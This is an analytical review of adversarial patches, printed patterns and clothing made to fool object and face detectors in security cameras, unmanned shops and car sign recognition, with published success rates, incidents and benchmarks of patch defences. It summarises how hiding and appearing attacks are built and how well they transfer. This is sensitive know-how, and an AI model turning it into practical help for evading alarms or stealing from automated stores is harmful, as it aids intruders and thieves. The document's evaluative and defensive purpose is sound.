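These are much stronger results than a few example videos. The 2022 clothing hid a person standing still in more than nine frames out of ten, but a person walking in fewer than half. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to moving limbs, which cover parts of the pattern and expose more of the body's ordinary shape. The newer pattern may have done better partly because they made it for YOLOv5, the detector used in this part of the study, but took the rival patterns ready-made from other researchers.

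In a separate set of 525 real photographs of people in the new clothing, the score fell below 0.5 in 392, or about 75%. The mean score was 0.39, compared with 0.84 for ordinary clothes. Versions made for YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 worked from most directions but failed almost completely from some positions behind the wearer.

For a burglar alarm, the length of an unbroken run of misses matters more than the average miss rate. Huang and colleagues measured these runs in a simulated street crossing with YOLOv2. The longest run was typically about 11 frames and at most about 29, which would be about half a second and just over a second at their real camera's rate of 25 frames per second. An alarm that sounds on any single detection would probably still have caught the intruder, but one that waits for a person to stay in view for several seconds might not have.

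### A shop without staff

*Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (Na, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested printed patches in a setting much closer to a working system. In an unmanned store, cameras recognise the products and the system charges the customer automatically. Operators have begun to replace depth cameras and weight sensors with ordinary cameras to save money, so the system relies more on the detector. If the detector misses a product, the customer may leave without paying for it, so a hiding attack here resembles one on an absence-required check.

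The researchers pointed a webcam at a shelf and recorded at 30 frames per second. They trained YOLOv5 to recognise 21 kinds of snack and 10 kinds of fruit, then placed real snacks and realistic models of fruit on the shelf. They printed the patches in two sizes and filmed them in bright and dim light, from the front and from the side. For each attack they chose five products at random from each group and recorded 150 consecutive frames per trial. For attacks meant to make the detector report a particular product, they also chose five target classes.

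The table compares the success rates, in per cent, of the printed patches and digital versions of the same attacks. Where Na and colleagues tried two starting patterns, it shows the higher rate.

| Attack and products | Noise patch, digital | Made on the shop's model, digital | Made on the shop's model, printed | Made on Faster R-CNN, digital | Made on a stand-in, digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
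| Hiding, snacks | 33.6 | 91.1 | **69.1** | 50.3 | 71.7 |
| Hiding, fruit | 39.4 | 95.1 | **77.6** | 55.7 | 65.0 |
| Appearing, snacks | 0.3 | 34.7 | **24.0** | 1.3 | 11.6 |
| Appearing, fruit | 0.6 | 47.9 | **44.6** | 0.8 | 21.0 |
| Mislabelling, snacks | 0.1 | 18.0 | **10.1** | 0.5 | 5.8 |
| Mislabelling, fruit | 0.8 | 23.4 | **10.2** | 1.3 | 10.4 |

Printing the patterns lowered the success rate of hiding attacks by about 20 percentage points, but the attacks still worked in most frames. Mislabelling was hardest because the pattern has to both stop the detector from reporting the real product and make it report the chosen one. Many failed mislabelling attempts still hid the product, which would be just as useful to a thief.

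The 150 frames of a trial cover only five seconds of a nearly still scene, so they are not 150 independent tests. The hiding result comes from just five snacks and five kinds of fruit. At the average success rate of 69.1%, the attack fails in about 46 of the 150 frames, or for about a second and a half. A checkout that charges for anything it detects even once would probably have charged for most of these snacks.

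The printed noise control covered only one snack and one fruit. With a noise patch, the detector recognised the snack correctly in all but 4 frames and the fruit in all but 2. In the digital tests, which used far more images, noise alone hid 34% of snacks and 39% of fruit from YOLOv5, and 66% and 70% from Faster R-CNN. The adversarial pattern clearly has some effect of its own, but simple obstruction may explain more of the printed result than the two control trials suggest.

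#### Differences between classes

The success of the appearing attacks varied widely by target product, which the averages don't show. On the shelf, the detector never reported some target products but readily reported others, whatever the patch was attached to. In the digital tests, the best patches succeeded in 79% of cases for one snack and in every case for one fruit. YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN had similar weak classes, and Na and colleagues suspect the cause is fragile features in the training images, of the kind Ilyas and colleagues described.

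A thief can choose a product that is easy to imitate, but someone at a gate has no such choice, because the gate opens only for a person or a face. The security of a presence-required check therefore depends heavily on how easy the "person" class is to imitate, which a test with snacks and fruit cannot determine.

#### Attacks without the shop's model

The last two columns of the table cover attackers who do not have the shop's model. Patches made on a Faster R-CNN still hid about half of the products, but noise alone hid more than a third, so the pattern added only about 17 percentage points. Appearing and mislabelling attacks almost never succeeded, with a rate of at most 4.4% even for the three most vulnerable classes.

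A stand-in trained on the shop model's outputs did much better, especially for hiding attacks, but the conditions favoured the attacker. The stand-in was a larger version of the same YOLOv5, Na and colleagues started both models from published weights, and they trained the stand-in on the shop's own images. A real attacker would have to collect images and query the system many times, perhaps in view of other customers. These tests were also digital, and success on a real shelf would be lower if printing weakened the patches as much as it weakened those made on the shop's model.

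### Finding a face at an entrance

Many entry systems first find a face in the image and then compare it with stored ones. Printed glasses from 2016 attack the comparison, making the system mistake the wearer for someone else. Lu and colleagues pointed out in their first paper that the researchers who made the glasses had photographed each case only once, from a short distance. An attack on face detection prevents the system from finding a face at all.

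Lu and colleagues attacked a face detector based on Faster R-CNN. They fitted a three-dimensional model of the face to each video frame so that a pattern could follow the skin as the head moved. They optimised the pattern on one set of videos and drew it digitally onto faces in another, and the detector missed faces that it had reliably found before. A barely visible change could hide a face in a single picture, but a pattern that worked across a whole video had to alter the face considerably.

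Lu and colleagues thought the detector reported faces too readily, so they raised its threshold τ from 0.6 to 0.8, which made the attack easier. For a face with a score s of 0.90, this cuts the margin Xu and colleagues use, log s − log τ, from 0.41 to 0.12. The result shows that face detectors, like other object detectors, are vulnerable to adversarial attacks, but it is poor evidence of how a printed pattern would perform in front of an entrance camera.

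Hiding a face helps an attacker mainly against a system that searches for banned visitors, because the system never checks the identity of a face that its detector misses.

### The tested model and the chosen scene

Most of the high success rates above come from testing patterns on the same detector they were made for. Two 2026 studies show how much this matters, because both retested the approach of Thys and colleagues on newer models and got very different results.

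Huang and colleagues tested the patch as its inventors had released it, made for YOLOv2. Small versions of YOLOv8, YOLOv10 and YOLOv12 still detected 92% to 97% of the people who wore it in the test images. They detected 95% to 97% of those who wore the clothing from 2022. Huang and colleagues' own pattern, also made for YOLOv2 in this comparison, reduced detection to 64% on YOLOv8 and 67% on YOLOv10 but left it at 92% on YOLOv12.

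Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, report that the 2019 method reduces AP on YOLOv8 to 16, on a scale where the detector's output without a patch counts as 100. The gap is most likely because they made a new patch for each detector. If so, the original patch would be nearly obsolete, but the method behind it would still work for anyone who has the target detector's weights. Their own method reduced AP to 7 on YOLOv8 and to 28 on Faster R-CNN, again with a patch made for each detector.

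Published transfer figures should be read with some caution, even within one study. In one comparison, Huang and colleagues report a 79% success rate for their YOLOv2 pattern against Faster R-CNN, but in another, patterns made on YOLO models succeed against it in only 4% to 30% of cases. They do not explain the difference. The lower range agrees better with the weak transfer that other researchers have found between such different designs.

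The researchers also choose where the camera goes and what the wearer does. Yan and colleagues tested a printed patch 24 centimetres square from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, facing the camera and turned 30 degrees to either side. They describe the success rates as high, especially at 1 to 1.5 metres, and call 1.5 metres far-range. That distance might suit a door panel, but a yard camera has to detect people many times further away, where the same patch covers far fewer pixels. With only 20 trials per position, a measured success rate of 80% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so small differences between positions could be due to chance.

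Volunteers in these studies know where the camera is and can hold the pattern in view. An intruder may have to walk past a second camera, carry something or turn round. However, an attacker who buys the same device can rehearse at home and needs to succeed only once at the real entrance.

An operator would learn more from a test that uses the installed camera, detector and threshold, has someone without access to the model make the pattern, and measures results per walk instead of per frame. The test would also need a control walk with an ordinary sheet of the same size. None of the studies described here meets all these conditions.

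## Commercial products, public demonstrations and incidents

Researchers tested most of the printed patterns in the previous section on detectors they had downloaded or trained themselves. An intruder has to fool a commercial product, whose maker rarely publishes the model, the threshold or the rule for combining frames. The best measurement of how well published attacks work under those conditions comes from research on cars.

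### Traffic signs and four cars on sale

Many new cars have a camera behind the windscreen that reads traffic signs and displays them to the driver. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether printed patterns could hide signs from four such cars, all 2023 or 2024 models from leading brands in the United States. (A different Wang led the work on Daedalus.)

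Wang and colleagues chose the three published methods that had already hidden a real sign from a model other than the one used to design the pattern. These were RP2 (the 2018 sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues), SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). None of the three teams had released its code, so Wang's team rebuilt the attacks from the papers and consulted the original researchers. Under the original test conditions, the rebuilt RP2 and FTE did about as well as the originals, and the rebuilt SIB did better, with a success rate of 84.5% compared with 60.5%. Poor copies are therefore unlikely to explain the results on the cars.

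The team calculated each pattern once on YOLOv5 and once on Faster R-CNN, which gave six patterns for each kind of sign. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only 25 mph speed-limit signs, and one recognised both, so there were five functions to attack. For each of the 30 combinations of function and pattern, the researchers drove towards the sign three times at 5 mph, starting about 50 metres away, on an empty rooftop car park in afternoon sun. The attack counted as a success only if the car failed to display the sign at the moment the driver needed it. With unaltered signs, every function worked in every run.

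| Method | Transfer success in the original paper (%) | Combinations that succeeded on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9 | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1 | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8 | 0 of 10 |

Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed in all three runs and two succeeded in all three. The success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. FTE, which had by far the highest published rate, never worked in these tests, although its inventors had also fooled a commercial car of undisclosed make.

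The two averages measure different things. The original papers mostly averaged over video frames or ranges of distance, so a pattern that hid a sign in half the frames scored about 50%. The tests on cars counted whole approaches to a sign, which corresponds to counting whole walks past a security camera. By that count, the same pattern would probably score zero on three of the four cars, because once their systems detect a sign, even briefly, they store it until the car has passed it. Wang and colleagues suspect that this memory explains much of the attacks' low success rate, although the one car that showed no such memory also resisted every attack.

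### Large differences between products

Both successes were against one car's stop-sign recognition. Two of the six patterns hid the stop sign from that car every time, but none hid the speed-limit sign from it. The other four functions withstood all six patterns, so the average of 6.67% describes none of the products.

An attacker who picked one of the six stop-sign patterns at random would have had a one-in-three chance of success against the vulnerable car. Testing all six first on a car of the same model would have shown which two worked. Wang and colleagues reported the weakness to the manufacturer and did not name the car.

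The samples are too small to show how common such weaknesses are. One vulnerable function out of five is compatible with a true share anywhere from under 1% to about 70%, even if the five had been a random sample, which they were not. With only three runs per combination, a pattern that failed every time could still succeed in up to 63% of approaches at 95% confidence, and one that succeeded every time could have a true success rate as low as 37%. Earlier tests on cars provided even weaker evidence because, according to Wang and colleagues, the researchers had tried each attack only once.

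Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This looks too high. To keep the cars anonymous, they list five models and say they tested four of them, but 33.2% is the combined share of all five brands. Depending on which brand they didn't test, the other four account for roughly 19% to 30%. The estimate also assumes that every model a brand sells uses the same system.

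### From cars to gates and yards

The test on cars resembles an attack on an entrance camera in the most important ways. The attackers did not know the model, could change only the scene, and targeted a finished product. A high success rate on a downloaded detector was a poor predictor of success against the cars, and there is no obvious reason why it would be a better predictor for security cameras.

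The 6.67% figure does not apply to a yard camera, because some conditions made the attack on the car easier than an attack on a yard camera would be, and others made it harder. It was easier because a stop sign is rigid and faces the road, while an intruder's clothes fold and the intruder may have to turn away from the camera.

Other differences favour the intruder. The moving car's camera films the sign from 50 metres down to a few metres, so the pattern has to work over a wide range of sizes, whereas a visitor at a door panel can stand at whatever distance suits the pattern. A door camera to practise on is also much cheaper than a car, and its maker may have used a published model with few changes, as most of the public detection projects on GitHub do. In that case the attacker has weights close to the target's and doesn't need the attack to transfer between unrelated models.

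Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on the cars. Their results are therefore relevant to absence-required checks, such as an intruder alarm, but don't include a success rate for attacks on a gate that opens when it detects a face. An appearing attack on such a gate might need to work for only a moment, so its success rate could be quite different.

RAND, a US research institute, studied how feasible it would be for an opponent to hide things from the US military's image-recognition systems. Its researchers regard experiments with full knowledge of the model and direct access to the image data as the attacker's best case, and see developing the attack as only one of several obstacles. The results on cars fit this view, but they also show that the other obstacles do not protect every product, because two patterns made without any access to the car's model worked in every run.

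The best-known evidence on commercial security cameras has a different form. It consists of demonstrations by individuals, which reach the public through news reports.

### Early demonstrations with clothing

Artists and security specialists have shown patterned fabrics for about a decade. In 2016 the Berlin artist Adam Harvey worked on Hyperface, a textile with a pattern that a computer would detect as eyes and mouths. It is an appearing attack, meant to overwhelm a face detector with too many faces.

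In 2019 a designer named Rose brought clothing that number-plate readers mistake for plates to DEF CON, a large hacker conference in Las Vegas. According to The Irish Times' *The fashion line designed to trick surveillance cameras*, Rose compared the work to reporting a flaw in a phone and said "I was shocked it was so easy". Rose wanted to persuade people who depend on plate readers to find better ways to verify the readings.

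Both projects exploit the same weakness that makes a tiny person-detection model react to a poster. The system looks for a certain kind of pattern and cannot independently check whether a real face or car is behind it. Neither project needs much precision, because any false report will do. Hiding a person takes more precision, because the pattern must work the whole time the person is in view.

### noRecognition and the wrapped car

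Bill Swearingen, a security specialist from Kansas City, presented a project called noRecognition at DEF CON on 7 August 2026. According to the security company Bitdefender, the core of the project is a reinforcement learning model that generates patterns, tests them on detectors and uses the results to generate better ones.

In *The Camouflage Hoodie*, rawveg (2026) cites the news site TechCrunch for the most quoted figure, the 31 million tests that Swearingen is said to have run against eleven detection systems. According to rawveg, some of these systems came from camera hardware, although reports often describe them as open models that anyone can download. One was the YOLOv5 model from the plate-reading cameras of Flock Safety, whose products monitor roads in thousands of American communities. If so, Swearingen could test patterns on a product's own model as often as he liked, an advantage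 that Wang and colleagues lacked.

Paganini (2026), in *Project noRecognition*, gives the 31 million figure as a count of patterns, while other reports give it as a count of tests. If every pattern went through all eleven systems, 31 million tests would amount to about 2.8 million patterns. The difference matters less than the fact that either number measures effort, not how well the patterns work. A very large search can even make a result look better than it is, because some patterns will do well by luck.

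If a detector misses a person in 14% of images anyway, and a program tries 2.8 million useless patterns on five unrelated images each, about 150 of the patterns would appear to hide the person every time. A program that picks the best performers would pick these. The solution is to retest the selected patterns on new images, and then on printed fabric in front of a camera, where far fewer trials are possible. Paganini calls the project's results promising but sees significant gaps between simulation and real-world use.

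For the public test at DEF CON, Swearingen and Donut Media, which makes videos about cars, covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of the patterns and drove it past a Flock camera. According to TechSpot, Swearingen told TechCrunch, "We proved it was effective." Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* also treats the demonstration as a success.

That verdict comes from the person who made the pattern and was raising money to sell it. The drive would count as a measurement only if someone reported how many times the car passed, how often the same camera recognised it without the wrap, and whether the camera still read the number plate. It is still more useful than another simulation, because the target was a product in its normal housing with its own lens and software. The drive makes it plausible that a pattern can work against that camera under some conditions,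 but doesn't show how often.

The pattern also leaves the recording intact. Bitdefender points out that a person watching the video would still see a car, but the software that identifies objects, logs plates and sends alerts fails. This is enough to defeat an unattended alarm, since nobody looks at the video unless the alarm sounds. A guard watching the screen would notice a car or a person covered in a loud pattern more easily than usual.

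Fast Company Middle East (2026) quotes Swearingen as saying that "beating a single model is a solved problem for me" and that he is still looking for one pattern that works across many models at once. This agrees with the laboratory results on transfer. A buyer who does not know which model a camera runs therefore cannot know whether the garment will work.

By 4 September 2026, rawveg reports, 1,138 people had pledged $194,103 for a T-shirt, hoodie or neck gaiter, although Swearingen had asked for only $5,000. Some of them may have expected protection from face recognition, which is a separate task from detecting a person. Swearingen's talk at the Black Hat security conference was titled "Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?", and a Shared Security Podcast interview with him under the same title covers why the two tasks differ. A pattern on the chest that hides the body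 from a person detector may still leave the face fully usable for recognition.

The security expert Schneier (2026), in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, calls such products mostly "security theater". He sees no reason to trust them without serious testing, and adds that even a tested pattern may stop working when the recognition software is updated. The 2026 retests of older patterns give some support to his second point, because newer YOLO models detected nearly everyone who wore them. An update may therefore defeat the patterns in circulation, but a camera that never receives updates, as is common with small devices, stays vulnerable to any pattern that has worked once.

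### Weckert's shirt in Berlin

The Berlin artist Simon Weckert made a patterned shirt in 2026 in response to new police cameras at Kottbusser Tor, a busy square and underground station. Software connected to these cameras analyses how people behave. In 404 Media's *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, the reporter describes standing in front of a camera connected to a large screen, where the detector drew a green box labelled "PERSON" around him. The box disappeared when he held the shirt in front of himself, came back when he took it away, and disappeared again when he put it back.

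The demonstration is good evidence that holding up the shirt made the detector fail. The box disappeared when the shirt was held up and returned when it was taken away, all within a short time, so a chance failure is unlikely. But the reporter did not wear the shirt, and did not describe holding up an ordinary shirt in the same position to test whether part of the effect came from covering the torso. In the experiments by Thys and colleagues, a patch of plain noise hid about 13% of the people the detector had found, so covering alone probably does not explain the whole effect.

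Weckert (2026) says in *Digital Camouflage* that he trained the pattern with open-source software by Hu and colleagues, who developed the AdvTexture clothing of 2022. In Dezeen's *Simon Weckert creates Digital Camouflage shirt to avoid AI video surveillance*, he describes the procedure as a loop: generate a candidate, measure how confidently the detector still finds the person, adjust the pattern and repeat. He tested the pattern against YOLO detectors and says that the results depend on the model, distance, angle and light. The shirt is a new application of a known method, and the green box behaved as one would expect from the published experiments when the detector is of the kind used for training.

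Weckert makes no claim about the cameras that prompted the work. He writes that "no one outside can verify" whether any government system reacts in the same way, and the manufacturer of the Berlin system is secret. He regards this as part of the work's message, because the city asks residents to accept a system they cannot test. He also states that the shirt is not a tool for evading the police and does not promise anonymity.

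Some of the coverage claims more than Weckert does. Dezeen describes the garment as a shirt that "cannot be detected using AI video systems", and 404 Media's headline refers to surveillance cameras in general. The demonstration used one detector, which Weckert chose. He photographed and filmed the shirt at Kottbusser Tor, but running his own detector on that footage doesn't show whether the shirt evades the police system. Four labels on his project page mark material as AI-generated, which is normal for an artwork but makes the pictures unsuitable as test results.

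A reasonable guess about the police cameras has to start from the measurements on cars, where most patterns made for public models failed against unknown products but a few worked every time. This suggests that the shirt would more likely fail than succeed in Berlin, though this is very uncertain. The Berlin system also analyses behaviour, and it may not rely on the same kind of bounding box around a person. The police or the manufacturer could test the shirt by having someone wear it across the square a few dozen times.

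Unlike the residents of Berlin, the owner of a gate or yard camera can test a shirt of this kind by walking past the camera in it and then in an ordinary shirt. If the camera fails to detect them in the patterned shirt, that would reveal a real weakness, but a detection would show only that this pattern does not work on this camera.

### Failures without an attacker

Detectors that guard people and buildings also fail when nobody is trying to fool them. Jalopnik reports that the town of Roseville in California found that its Flock cameras read number plates correctly only 29% of the time. Reading a plate is harder than detecting a car, so the figure is weak evidence of how often the cameras miss cars altogether. But a camera that often makes mistakes with ordinary cars may also miss the wrapped Toyota for reasons unrelated to the wrap. Without a control drive in an unwrapped car, a demonstration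 can't show whether the wrap caused the miss.

Schools in the United States provide the clearest examples involving people. Some run software that searches images from their existing security cameras for guns. This is an absence-required check, because the school day continues normally as long as the detector reports nothing.

In October 2025 such a system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, reported a student's crisp packet as a gun. Police officers drew their weapons, handcuffed the student and searched him. The school's principal said that security staff had already reviewed the image and cancelled the alert, but that she had not realised this and had passed the report on to the school's police officer. Omnilert, which supplies the software, acknowledged the false report but said the process had worked as intended, because the software is meant to send images to a human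 reviewer.

This false report was much worse than an inconvenience for the student. False reports are bound to outnumber real ones. If a school district has 1,000 cameras and each produces one false gun report a year, its staff will see almost three a day, while years may pass without a real gun appearing on camera. How people respond to an alert therefore matters as much as the detector's accuracy.

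Omnilert's software missed a gun at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025, when a student shot and killed a 16-year-old girl in the cafeteria and then himself. The school district attributed the failure to the position of the shooter and the weapon relative to the cameras. The software later raised an alarm when armed police officers came into view.

If that explanation is right, a more robust network would have made no difference, since no detector can find a gun that the camera does not show. An attacker may therefore not need an adversarial pattern. Keeping a gun under a jacket until the last moment defeats any camera-based gun detector, whichever model it uses.

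Evolv Technologies sells walk-through scanners that use electromagnetic fields and software meant to tell weapons from harmless objects. In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission accused the company of making false claims about how well the scanners did this. According to the complaint, the scanners had missed weapons in schools, including a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing in 2022, while raising alarms over items such as laptops and water bottles. Evolv agreed to a settlement that bars it from making unsupported claims and allows certain schools to cancel their contracts.

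The scanners do not use camera images, so the case is not evidence about adversarial patterns or image detectors. It is still relevant to buyers of any automatic check, because the Commission complained that the scanners' actual performance on ordinary visitors did not match the advertising. If a vendor has not shown a product's error rate without an attacker, buyers have no basis for estimating the rate with one.

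### Records of deliberate attacks

No well-known incident involves a criminal who used a calculated pattern to get past a person or object detector. Two public collections are the natural places to look for one. The AI Incident Database gathers cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did, and relies largely on press reports. MITRE ATLAS, run by a non-profit organisation that works for the US government, catalogues techniques for attacking AI systems, with case studies. It labels each case as an incident or an exercise, which matters because researchers carried out many of the attacks themselves.

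One incident in ATLAS comes close to access control. From 2018, two people in China defeated the face check of a government tax system and used the access to issue fraudulent invoices, which brought in about $77 million. They turned photographs of other people into videos and used altered phones to feed these to the system in place of the live camera image. The attack targeted the camera link and did not involve calculating a perturbation.

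By contrast, ATLAS lists an attack with a physical pattern on a commercial face identification service as an exercise by MITRE's own team. The exercise confirms that such attacks can work on commercial products, but not that criminals use them.

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue from several industrial cases that actual attackers subvert machine-learning systems with simple tactics. In one case, fraudulent web pages evaded a commercial detector trained to recognise the look of well-known sites. The attackers had mostly used simple techniques such as blurring or cropping a company's logo. These changes altered the detector's output, so they count as attacks on it, but finding them did not require its gradients.

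The same reasoning applies to a yard camera. A printed pattern gives an intruder little advantage as long as they can come over the wall where the camera does not reach. This is probably the main reason for the lack of known cases, and it could change. Swearingen's backers can now order a garment without understanding how it works, so trying the method takes far less skill and effort than it did, though its success against an unknown camera remains doubtful.

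### Attacks that would leave no report

The lack of known cases offers little reassurance, because successful attacks can go unnoticed or unreported. A hiding attack produces no alarm, so nobody has a reason to look at the video. Some cameras record only when the detector reports something, so they would have no video of the attack. If the owner discovers a break-in, the missed detection looks like the ordinary errors that small detectors often make. An investigator who notices the intruder's odd shirt would still have to connect it with the missed detection. The owner and manufacturer also gain little from publicizing the attack, and a database that relies on press reports will not include it unless one of them does.

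Suppose, for illustration, that victims notice one attack in ten, that investigators identify the cause in a tenth of those cases, and that a tenth of the identified cases become public. Then one attack in 1,000 leads to a public report. If criminals had carried out 1,000 such attacks, there would still be a 37% chance of no public report. With 10,000 attacks, that chance would fall to about one in 22,000. On these assumptions, the lack of public reports is evidence against widespread use, but it does not show whether criminals use these attacks rarely or not at all.

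Appearing attacks are somewhat easier to discover. A gate that opens for a printed face logs the event, and a stored image would show that nobody was there. The lack of reports is therefore slightly better evidence that attacks have not occurred on presence-required checks than on intruder alarms. The only reliable way to find an intruder that an alarm missed is to compare continuous video with the detector's log, including hours with no entries.

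## Comparative tests of defences

A manufacturer can defend a detector by cleaning each image before the detector processes it, or by training the detector on attacked images. Researchers have proposed many defences of both kinds, but most choose the attacks, patch sizes and detectors they test their own defence with. A good result in the paper that introduces a defence is therefore a poor guide to how it compares with others. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, write that the lack of a standard evaluation has held back defences for detectors, which lag behind those for classifiers.

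### Finding and erasing patches

The usual defence against patches is a filter that runs before the detector. It finds the areas of the image that look like a patch, then blackens, blurs or fills them in. An operator can add such a filter to an existing system without changing the detector.

Filters differ mainly in how they recognise a patch. LGS (2019) looks for strong brightness changes between neighbouring pixels. Jedi (2023) looks for areas of high entropy, where the pixel values are hard to predict. SAC (2022) and NAPGuard (2024) use networks trained on example patches. PAD (2024) uses Segment Anything, a general-purpose model that divides an image into objects, and looks for areas that don't fit their surroundings. NutNet (2024) uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, to find blocks that differ from the ordinary images it was trained on.

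A filter that erases adversarial patches can miss a patch, which leaves the attack in place. It can also erase something harmless. If it erases the person at the gate, it causes the detector to miss them even when there is no attack. A useful test therefore has to measure accuracy both on unaltered images and under attack.

### A benchmark of eleven defences

Zheng, Sun and colleagues compared 11 defences under common conditions in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025). They used 13 attack methods against 11 detectors to make 94 patches, then pasted each patch digitally onto people in 1,000 photographs from INRIA and COCO, producing 94,000 images. They made the patches with full knowledge of the detectors but, in the main test, without taking the defences into account.

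The table gives the AP for people under hiding attacks. The lowest value is the worst result across all detectors and attacks. The next section covers two certified defences, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker.

| Defence | What it looks for or uses | Average AP | Lowest AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30.7 | |
| NutNet | Blocks unlike ordinary images | **76.5** | **55.8** |
| PAD | Areas that do not fit their surroundings | 76.1 | 41.0 |
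| NAPGuard | Trained patch detector | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| LGS | Strong local brightness changes | 71.6 | 29.6 |
| Ad-YOLO | Trained patch detector | 63.1 | 26.6 |
| SAC | Network trained to outline patches | 60.9 | 20.6 |
| Jedi | High entropy | 58.9 | 19.0 |
| Zmask | Unusually strong activations inside a network | 56.7 | 6.4 |
| DIFFender | Image-generating model | 56.2 | 12.0 |

The three best defences perform almost equally well on average but differ by up to 15 points in their worst cases. The worst case matters more for a presence check because the attacker chooses the patch. NutNet performs clearly better than the other two in the worst case, although it also loses a lot of accuracy.

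In some cases a defence lowered a detector's AP, which the averages don't show. YOLOv7 resisted the patches fairly well without a defence, with an AP of 65.1. NutNet lowered this to 63.7 and DIFFender to 56.5, while NAPGuard raised it to 77.7. An operator therefore can't assume that the defence with the best average will help a particular detector.

#### Locating a patch and restoring the detection

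Zheng and colleagues found that a filter's accuracy in locating patches is a poor measure of the protection it gives, although some inventors had judged their filters this way. Against the patch method of Thys and colleagues, the areas that NAPGuard marked had an IoU of 65% with the real patches over all images, compared with 21% for NutNet. The resulting AP was nevertheless similar, at 74.4 for NAPGuard and 72.3 for NutNet.

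A likely reason is that a filter doesn't need to remove the whole patch. The patch's effect depends on many coordinated changes, so erasing part of it may be enough to disrupt it. Marking too much background lowers the overlap but does little damage as long as the person remains visible. The filters located large patches more accurately than small ones but restored fewer detections, perhaps because a large patch covers more of the person.

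#### Patches that look natural

Filters did little against patches designed to resemble ordinary pictures, such as a dog or a cartoon. For two such attacks, six defences changed the AP by between −6 and +13 points, compared with gains of 18 to 40 points against the patches of Thys and colleagues. Earlier researchers had attributed the poor results to fine detail being less conspicuous in natural-looking patches. Zheng and colleagues measured little difference in fine detail and concluded instead that these patches differ statistically from the ones the filters were built to find.

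This weakness matters less than it seems, because the natural-looking patches were also much weaker attacks. Without a defence, they left the AP at 71 to 73, compared with 34 for the patches of Thys and colleagues. With NAPGuard, detectors still did about as well against the natural-looking patches as against the conspicuous ones, or better.

If the statistical explanation is right, training a filter on more varied patches should help. Zheng and colleagues retrained three filters on part of their collection and tested them on two attacks that the training images did not include. Against one of these, AP rose from 4.2 to 71.3 with SAC and from 52.2 to 73.2 with NAPGuard, but only from 18.3 to 22.4 with Ad-YOLO. A trained filter is thus limited by its examples, which can't include patches that nobody has designed yet.

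### Distance, angle and light

For a real-world test, Zheng and colleagues chose 30 patches and took 540 pictures with a phone from 3, 6 and 9 metres, at angles of up to 90 degrees to either side and at five light levels. The attacks weakened with distance, and average precision (AP) rose from about 60 at 3 metres to 85 at 9 metres. The defences did worst when the patch was turned no more than 30 degrees away from the camera, with an AP 30% to 50% lower than at other angles. Brighter light weakened the attacks and improved the defences.

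The hardest case for a defence is therefore probably a visitor who stands close to the camera and faces it in poor light, as often happens at a door panel at night. With only 18 pictures per patch, the results are more reliable for trends than for the success rate at any one position.

Most defences that had done well on digital images also did well here. PAD was the exception, because it often misidentified people as patches and erased them. Its near-first place in the main benchmark would mislead anyone choosing a defence for a real camera.

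Patch defences also do worse on high-resolution images. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports that NAPGuard's AP for finding patches fell from 99 on INRIA to between 43 and 58 on high-resolution street scenes, where the people and their patches were small. On some of these scenes, the attack succeeded more often with PAD than without it. A yard camera that covers a wide area produces similar images.

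### Rebuilding the image

A filter that blackens a patch leaves a hole that the detector may misread. *DISPATCH* (Ma, Aldeen and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a diffusion model to replace suspicious areas with plausible content. A diffusion model is a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic images in small steps, and it can also fill in missing parts of a picture.

DisPatch first covers half of the image in a chessboard pattern, 32 cells wide and 32 high. The diffusion model fills each covered cell using the visible cells around it. DisPatch then repeats the process with the other half covered and combines the new cells into a fully rebuilt image. Ordinary areas should change little, because their surroundings make them predictable, while an adversarial pattern should change considerably.

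The next step measures the change at each pixel:

D = √((R − R′)² + (G − G′)² + (B − B′)²)

R, G and B are the original red, green and blue values, and R′, G′ and B′ are the rebuilt ones. After smoothing these differences, DisPatch sorts the pixels into two groups, one with small changes and one with large changes, and replaces only the pixels with large changes. The sorting always produces two groups, so it replaces some pixels even when no patch is present. This does little harm if the new content resembles the old.

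The table gives averages over three detectors for each kind of attack. The appearing attacks come from 873 test images in APRICOT, a collection of photographs of real printed patches. An appearing attack counts as a success if the detector reports any false object on the patch with a confidence score above 0.3.

| Measure | No defence | NutNet | PAD | DisPatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP on unaltered images | 93.9 | 94.3 | 93.9 | **95.1** |
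| AP under hiding attacks | 68.6 | 81.2 | 87.2 | **89.3** |
| Success of appearing attacks, any object (%) | 42.4 | 25.0 | 33.8 | **24.8** |
| Success of appearing attacks, chosen object (%) | 8.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 | **1.3** |

DisPatch did not reduce AP on unaltered images. Ma and colleagues suspect that rebuilding the images made them more like COCO, on which both the detectors and the diffusion model had been trained. An operator whose camera produces very different pictures may not see the same benefit. The average share of objects found at several levels of box accuracy fell slightly, from 71.8% to 70.5%.

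The results for appearing attacks matter for gates that open when they detect somebody. PAD fills patches with black, and some detectors reported the black areas as objects. With SAC in front of an SSD detector, the success rate of appearing attacks, counting false objects of any kind, rose from 31.5% to 43.7%. A filter chosen because it works well against hiding attacks could therefore make such a gate less secure.

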